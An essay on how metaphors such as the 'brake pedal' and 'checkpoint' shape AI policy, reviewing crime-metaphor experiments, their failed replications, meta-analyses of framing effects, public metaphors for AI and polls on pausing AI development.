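In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas examines 55 analogies for AI. He argues that the analogies people use for a technology affect what engineers build, what investors fund, which experts study the results, which problems reach politicians, which remedies politicians consider, and how judges apply old laws to new cases.

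Some of his best examples are metaphors for the internet. "Information superhighway" suggested national infrastructure under federal regulation, while "web" suggested something that had grown by itself and was beyond regulation. The American military treated "cyberspace" as another domain of war, like land or sea, which helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command.

Judges often have to choose an analogy because no existing law mentions the new technology. American law shields websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer might get some of that protection if the chatbot resembles a search engine, but may be liable for its output if the chatbot counts as a creator of content. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the generators collage tools that store compressed copies of the artists' work. Defenders compared the generators to an art inspector taking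 measurements, which would probably be legal.

These cases are good evidence that people fight over analogies, but weaker evidence that the analogies decide who wins, because people may choose analogies that suit what they already want. A general who wants a cyber command, for example, has a reason to talk about cyberspace. Maas's argument is strongest once a comparison is written into law, because courts then have to apply it whether or not it still fits. The Outer Space Treaty, for instance, banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could put them in space without completing an orbit.

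The car metaphor carries a risk of this kind because it presents AI as a product. Maas warns that product-safety law is a poor model for AI, since it may miss dangers that arise during development. A car still in the factory rarely hurts anyone outside it, but an AI model can be dangerous before anybody sells it, as the attack on Hugging Face demonstrated. Legislators who think of AI as a car may therefore write rules that apply only once a model is on sale.

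Even the word "frontier" is a metaphor. The Institute for Law & AI review notes that it suggests danger and opportunity in a wild place with little organised oversight. The word also suggests that the land already exists and that somebody will settle it, which makes "nobody should go" sound unrealistic from the start.

### Whether talk of brakes flatters the companies

Saying that a car urgently needs a brake implies that the car is very fast, so critics hear warnings from AI companies as advertising. Quartz wrote that Amodei, in an earlier essay, was asking the world to believe that his company could "sell the engine and mind the speed limit". When Anthropic published its June paper, David Sacks replied that the company wanted the government "to save us from... you", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher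 and frequent critic of the industry, called the proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" aimed at the coming stock market listing.

The metaphor also helps the company less obviously, by making the people who chose to build the car look like worried motorists who have just discovered a fault. Freedom Bunker reproduces a post mocking Amodei's November essay as a plea to "pull the handbrake on everyone else".

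Anthropic's defenders reply that a warning can be good for business and still be true. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* observes that any market leader would like its competitors to stop, but adds that Anthropic's leaders have worried about uncontrolled AI for years and "seem sincere". *Anthropic wants to hit the brakes while stepping on the accelerator* (Potarazu, 2026) reports supporters' view that a company can believe in a technology and also recognise its dangers. The people who built the car may be the first to know that something is wrong with it, so it would be foolish to ignore them because they profit.

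Outsiders can judge a company's costs somewhat more easily than its sincerity. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in its prospectus of 26 October. Five weeks later Amodei presented the delay as an example for the industry. The blog takes this as proof of good marketing, but the disclosure also makes the delay more believable, because a company can get into legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus. The blog adds that Anthropic's newest commercial models came out as usual on 9 November. The Straits Times reports that the company has since paused the general release of new frontier models, which could cost it sales.

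Clark's own remarks contain a better answer to the critics. MyJoyOnline's *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder* notes that he did not explain how to build a brake pedal, but he also compared AI to the oil boom of a century ago. Society responded to that boom with regulation, he said, so that people "didn't have to worry about the personalities" of those running the companies. This analogy puts the government in control, whereas the brake pedal metaphor doesn't specify who is. But the history is less comforting than he implied. The Supreme Court did not break up Standard Oil until 1911, four decades after its founding, and the rules that made people confident in oil did little to prevent climate change.

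A company's talk of brakes is much less self-flattering when the company wants someone else to be able to apply them. Anthropic's October draft bill did badly by this standard because it allowed the government to halt a model only in extreme cases. Amodei's November essay did better, but it isn't binding.

### A test for any analogy

Maas recommends asking which features of AI an analogy emphasizes, which it obscures, what other comparison was available, and what each would mean for regulation. For control mechanisms, a listener can ask more specifically which of the six parts the analogy includes, which it leaves out, and who appears to hold control. The last step is to compare the answers with the actual proposal, because a good proposal may come with a bad analogy.

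The table applies the test to Clark's brake pedal and to the checkpoint from Amodei's September essay. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that, at a checkpoint, a model that reached a defined capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or be used.

| Question | Brake pedal | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Left out, beyond "AI development" in general | Named: advancing or deploying a model |
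| Trigger | Left out; the driver reacts to danger | Named: a capability threshold |
| Authority | Left out; somebody is driving | Implied: a guard, employer unknown |
| Verification | Left out; a driver can feel the car slow down | Partly named: the guard inspects evidence |
| Enforcement | Left out; a pedal needs no police | Implied: a barrier |
| Release condition | Left out; the driver lifts a foot | Named: proof of specific safety properties |
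| Who appears to hold control? | Whoever is in the driver's seat, probably the company | Whoever runs the checkpoint |

None of the six parts is clear from the brake pedal metaphor. That is reasonable for a remark about needing an option, and it explains why people with very different plans could all repeat it. Anyone who uses the metaphor to argue for a particular bill still has to specify all six parts.

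The checkpoint is a much better metaphor, which makes its gaps easier to miss. A government issues a traveller's passport, but most of a model's safety evidence comes from the company that wants to get through. The company may also decide whether its own model passes, as OpenAI did when it cleared Astra for release. And a checkpoint stops only the people who use that road, so it would miss a developer that kept its most capable model in a secret data centre.

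## Whether metaphors change opinions about AI policy

A checkpoint may be a better metaphor than a brake pedal, but this matters for policy only if metaphors affect what people want their governments to do. Writers on the subject often confuse three claims: that metaphors reflect the opinions people already hold, that metaphors change those opinions, and that changed opinions change policy. A survey can show that metaphors and opinions are correlated. To show that a metaphor changes opinions, researchers have to randomly assign some people to read it and others to read something else, then compare their opinions. Whether changed opinions change policy depends on politicians, so even a perfect experiment on the public could not answer that question.

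### The beast and the virus

The best-known experiments are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the answers without knowing which version each student had read. Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others mostly proposed social reform, such as better schools.

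The results match how 28 people in a separate survey said they would respond to a real beast or virus. They said they would hunt down the beast and kill or cage it, but would look for the source of the virus and try to prevent its spread.

In a second experiment, the two versions differed by a single word, and the gap was almost as large, at 71% against 54%. The word had no effect when people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose to investigate the police or prisons further, but the difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor influences how people interpret whatever they read next. If that holds for AI, a quotation about a missing brake pedal should influence readers more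 in a headline than at the end of an article.

Hardly anyone noticed the influence. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most of the rest pointed to the statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* reports a second set of experiments, in which the metaphors affected even people who could not remember them.

### A failed replication and a disputed answer

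Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four similar experiments and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and in the first two experiments they also asked people for their views before they read anything. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. The researchers needed the neutral version and the earlier question to separate the effect of the metaphor from the effect of reading about crime.

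The first three experiments had about 250 people each, which gave them less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect. The fourth had 1,026, which raised that chance to about 80%. Its average scores were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem.

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that Steen and colleagues had misclassified one of the five policies people could choose, a neighbourhood watch with more community outreach. People had rated this policy as slightly closer to enforcement in 2011, but a new sample rated it as closer to reform in 2014. The table shows how much the results depend on that policy. Its middle rows combine the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues with a new one by Thibodeau and Boroditsky.

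| Experiment | People | Beast group choosing enforcement | Virus group choosing enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphors in the text | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word changed | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2014 data, neighbourhood watch counted as enforcement | 876 | 54% | 61% |
| 2014 data, neighbourhood watch counted as reform | 876 | 34% | 30% |
| Two policies only, no neighbourhood watch | 521 | 61% | 53% |

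The new classification is reasonable, since it rests on ratings from 242 people and the old one on only 35. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky adopted it after the old one had not given the result they expected, and researchers who reclassify their data after seeing the results can often find the effect they expect. The experiment in the last row avoids this problem by letting people choose only between more street patrols and better education.

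Even that result is less certain than it seems. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report that 54.4% of the answers matched the metaphor, which is significantly more than half. However, most people preferred patrols whichever metaphor they read, so if slightly more people happened to be in the beast group, more than half of the answers would match even if the metaphor had no effect. A direct comparison of the two groups gives a difference of about 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 16, so the true effect could be zero or nearly as large as in 2011.

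In the same experiment, party made a much bigger difference than the metaphor did, with 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats choosing patrols. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that a single metaphor could produce larger differences than party did, but in their later data the party difference was larger.

Other researchers' experiments have also had mixed results. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* did find the beast and virus effect. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* found no overall effect from describing the pandemic as a war, but did find effects in some groups, such as right-wing participants. Subgroup results deserve less confidence, because researchers who examine enough groups will find some differences by chance.

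### How large the effect is

The largest meta-analysis of experiments on political metaphors supports a small effect. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. It included dissertations and conference papers because journals tend to publish experiments that find an effect. On average, metaphors moved people's beliefs and attitudes in the intended direction compared with non-metaphorical versions.

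Brugman and colleagues also found that metaphorical concepts had larger effects than metaphorical words. An article can present an election as a race by reporting who is ahead in the polls, even if it never uses the word "race". Similarly, an article about how many months China is behind the United States presents AI as a race. Adding a quotation about brakes to such an article might do little to change readers' impression.

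Meta-analyses often express the size of an effect as a correlation, *r*, where 0 means no effect. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor a Meta-Analysis* put the advantage of metaphors over literal language at *r* = 0.07, and a later analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 put it at 0.09. If opinion is evenly divided, an *r* of 0.07 corresponds to a difference of about 7 percentage points, such as 53.5% support in one group and 46.5% in the other. The 2011 crime experiments found effects about twice as large.

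Other choices of wording matter about as much as metaphor. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to mention the other side's arguments. The typical effect was about 0.10. O'Keefe and Hoeken, who wrote the review, also found that the choice that works better on average can easily work worse in the next message, so a campaign can't count on a metaphor that worked in one speech to work in another.

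A single metaphor probably moves opinion by 0 to 10 points among people who have just read it. The effect will usually be smaller in an actual debate, partly because many people never see the metaphor. If it moves its readers by 5 points but only a fifth of the public sees it, overall opinion moves by 1 point. Opponents also have their own metaphors, and someone who hears both the missing-brake metaphor and the race-with-China metaphor may end up with the opinion they started with.

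Göhring and Christmann, cited in the German replication, found that metaphors about current political issues, such as the refugee crisis, influenced only people who knew little about those issues. Metaphors might therefore influence opinions about AI treaties, which few people have studied, more than opinions about crime. That influence should shrink as people learn more and political parties take sides.

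Scholars who analyse political texts often describe metaphors as much more powerful than experimenters have found them to be. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), which reviewed 109 studies, suggests this may be because the metaphors text analysts examine are typically more negative and more extreme than the ones experimenters test. The experiments may therefore understate the effect of a very alarming metaphor, but text analysis alone can't show that readers changed their minds.

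### The public's own metaphors for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 people a month through the survey platform Prolific, missing four months because of technical problems. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like … because …" and then answered questions about how much they trusted AI and whether they expected to use it. The researchers disabled pasting and discarded 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's, leaving 11,790 metaphors.

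To group the metaphors, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for metaphors with similar meanings. Another program then found 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. For instance, the "synthesizer" group included both a chef combining ingredients and the stringing together of ideas. The most common groups were tools and brains, with 10% each, followed by search engines with 9% and assistants and robots with 8% each. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared AI to a thief.

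One participant compared AI to a car engine: "the more you put into it the more you get out of it." Brakes do not appear among the 20 groups, which is unsurprising because the question was about how AI works, not how fast companies should develop it.

The researchers also scored each metaphor for how human, warm and competent it made AI seem. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Comparisons to a teacher, a friend or an assistant became more common, while comparisons to a computer or a search engine became less common. The scores are rough because software produced them by comparing the metaphors with lists of words associated with warmth and competence. For example, it rated the complaint "It grinds my gears" as warm.

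People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warmer and more competent trusted it more and were more willing to use it. Those who compared it to a god or a brain also tended to trust it, while those who called it a thief did not. Age, gender, race, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors explained only another 3%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence explained a further 6%.

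This is good evidence that metaphors reflect opinion but, as Cheng and colleagues say, not that they change it. Someone may call AI a thief because they already distrust it, or a bad experience with a chatbot could produce both the distrust and the metaphor. The researchers also interviewed different people each month, so they could not see whether a person's trust changed after their metaphor did.

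Trust in AI is also different from support for controlling it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, but that trust in technology companies made no significant difference. A metaphor could therefore reduce trust in AI companies without increasing support for regulation.

### Experiments on AI

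Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, cite the crime experiments along with work that compared calling climate change a "war" with calling it a "race". They suggest that comparing computers to brains may similarly affect behaviour and policy. This is plausible, but their essay doesn't test it, and the failed replications make it less likely than it seemed in 2011.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three randomised experiments on a total of 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, emphasised its immediate harms or described its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, which still worried them much more. Because those headlines made factual claims as well as framing the subject, the results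 can't show what effect a metaphor would have if the facts stayed the same.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* also includes an experiment, but it is a conjoint experiment, in which participants compare policies whose features vary at random. This design shows how much each feature adds to a policy's appeal, so it is a good way to learn which regulations people prefer. It does not show whether describing AI as a car without brakes, a nuclear reactor or a race would change those preferences.

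None of these experiments tested the brake pedal metaphor or compared the words "pause", "slow" and "regulate" while keeping the policy the same. Politicians and companies who believe one of these words will persuade the public are mostly relying on evidence about other subjects.

### What polls on slowing AI measure

Polls on AI repeatedly find majorities in favour of some restraint, but the size of the majority varies with the question. All the polls in the table are American.

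| Question | Who asked | When and whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six-month pause on some AI development | YouGov | April 2023, adults | 58% to 61% in favour, depending on the wording |
| A similar pause, worded more neutrally | Rethink Priorities, a research organisation | April 2023, 2,444 adults | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| Slow AI development down or speed it up | YouGov, for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation | July 2023, 1,001 voters | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
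| Whether to develop superhuman AI | The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against it | Autumn 2025, 2,000 adults | 64% not until it is proven safe, or never |

The first two polls took place within weeks of each other and asked about nearly the same thing, yet support differs by 7 to 10 points, which is at least as large as the effect of a typical metaphor. Part of the gap comes from people who took no side. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 24% were neutral or did not know. Among those who took a side, 67% favoured the pause in that poll, compared with 72% to 76% in YouGov's versions.

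The 72% who wanted to slow down could agree without accepting a particular measure or thinking about its downsides. A question about a six-month pause is harder to agree with because it is more specific and gives people more to object to. The two figures therefore don't show that support for a pause rose by 21 points between April and July.

The 64% figure includes both people who want to wait for proof of safety and people who answered "never". The first group would accept a control mechanism with a release condition, while the second wants a permanent ban. Supporters of a pause and supporters of the Sanders–Casar ban could therefore both cite this figure.

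Even a small change in what a question covers can change people's answers. A 2023 Sentience Institute survey found that 63% of Americans supported banning AI smarter than people, and 69% supported banning sentient AI, meaning AI that is able to feel. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses data from the same series of surveys, notes that the questions referred to "robots/AIs", "AI systems", "LLMs" and "chatbots". People who imagine a robot may answer the same question differently from people who imagine a chatbot.

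*Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked people how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that "AI requires regulation". Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. This wording probably makes support look firmer than it is, because some people tend to agree with any statement, and "regulation" could mean anything from a warning label to a licence for every training run.

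A poll's sponsor that wants a particular answer can also choose which questions to ask and which results to publicise. The Future of Life Institute released its poll while it was collecting signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its figures may still be accurate, but a question written together with an opponent of the prohibition would be more convincing. All four polls were also conducted before the Hugging Face attack and the pauses of 2026, which may have changed opinion much more than any metaphor could.

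### From opinion to policy

In April 2023, a majority of people polled supported a six-month pause, but no pause followed. Agreeing with a pollster takes a few seconds and commits people to nothing. Politicians have more reason to act when people write to them or change their votes over an issue, but few people did either over a pause.

Public opinion does matter to policy in the longer run. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro reported in 1983 that when American opinion changed between 1935 and 1979, policy usually moved in the same direction afterwards, especially when the change was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. A 5-point shift that fades within a week is too small and brief to count as such a change. Some of the agreement between opinion and policy may exist because politicians lead opinion as well as follow it.

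Metaphors may affect which arguments people find relevant more than how many people support a policy. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who saw AI mainly as a risk had more political and more closely connected attitudes to regulating it. Among those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, support depended more on whether they thought a given policy was adequate. An advocate might therefore be more likely to persuade the second group by explaining how a licence works than by finding a more frightening comparison. But this study is also correlational, so it can't show that persuading someone to see AI as a risk would change how they think about regulating it.

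### How to test the brake pedal

An experiment on the brake metaphor could give adults one of four versions of a short article about the speed of AI development, all containing the same facts. The first would say, without a metaphor, that companies have no agreed way to slow down together. The second would open by saying that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal. The third would call AI development a race, and the fourth would use both metaphors, since people usually hear more than one side. A fifth group would read nothing about AI, to separate the effect of the metaphors from the effect of reading about AI at all.

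Participants would then answer separate questions about whether to build a way to slow AI development, whether to use it now, and who should control it. If people understand the metaphor as Clark meant it, the brake pedal should increase support for building the mechanism more than for using it now. It might also make people more willing to leave control with the companies, because drivers control their own brakes. A single question about "slowing AI" would not detect either effect.

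The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* when opinion is evenly divided, each group needs about

3.92 / *d*²

people. Detecting 18 points, roughly the effect in the first crime experiment, takes about 120 people per group. Detecting 5 points takes about 1,570, or nearly 8,000 in all five groups.

To avoid a dispute like the one over neighbourhood watches, researchers should also have a separate sample rate what each answer means before the experiment. They should publish their classification and planned analysis in advance so that they can't adjust either later. They should also record what participants already know about AI, and question them again a few weeks after the experiment. They could invite participants to message their representative in Congress, to test whether the metaphor affects what people do as well as what they say.
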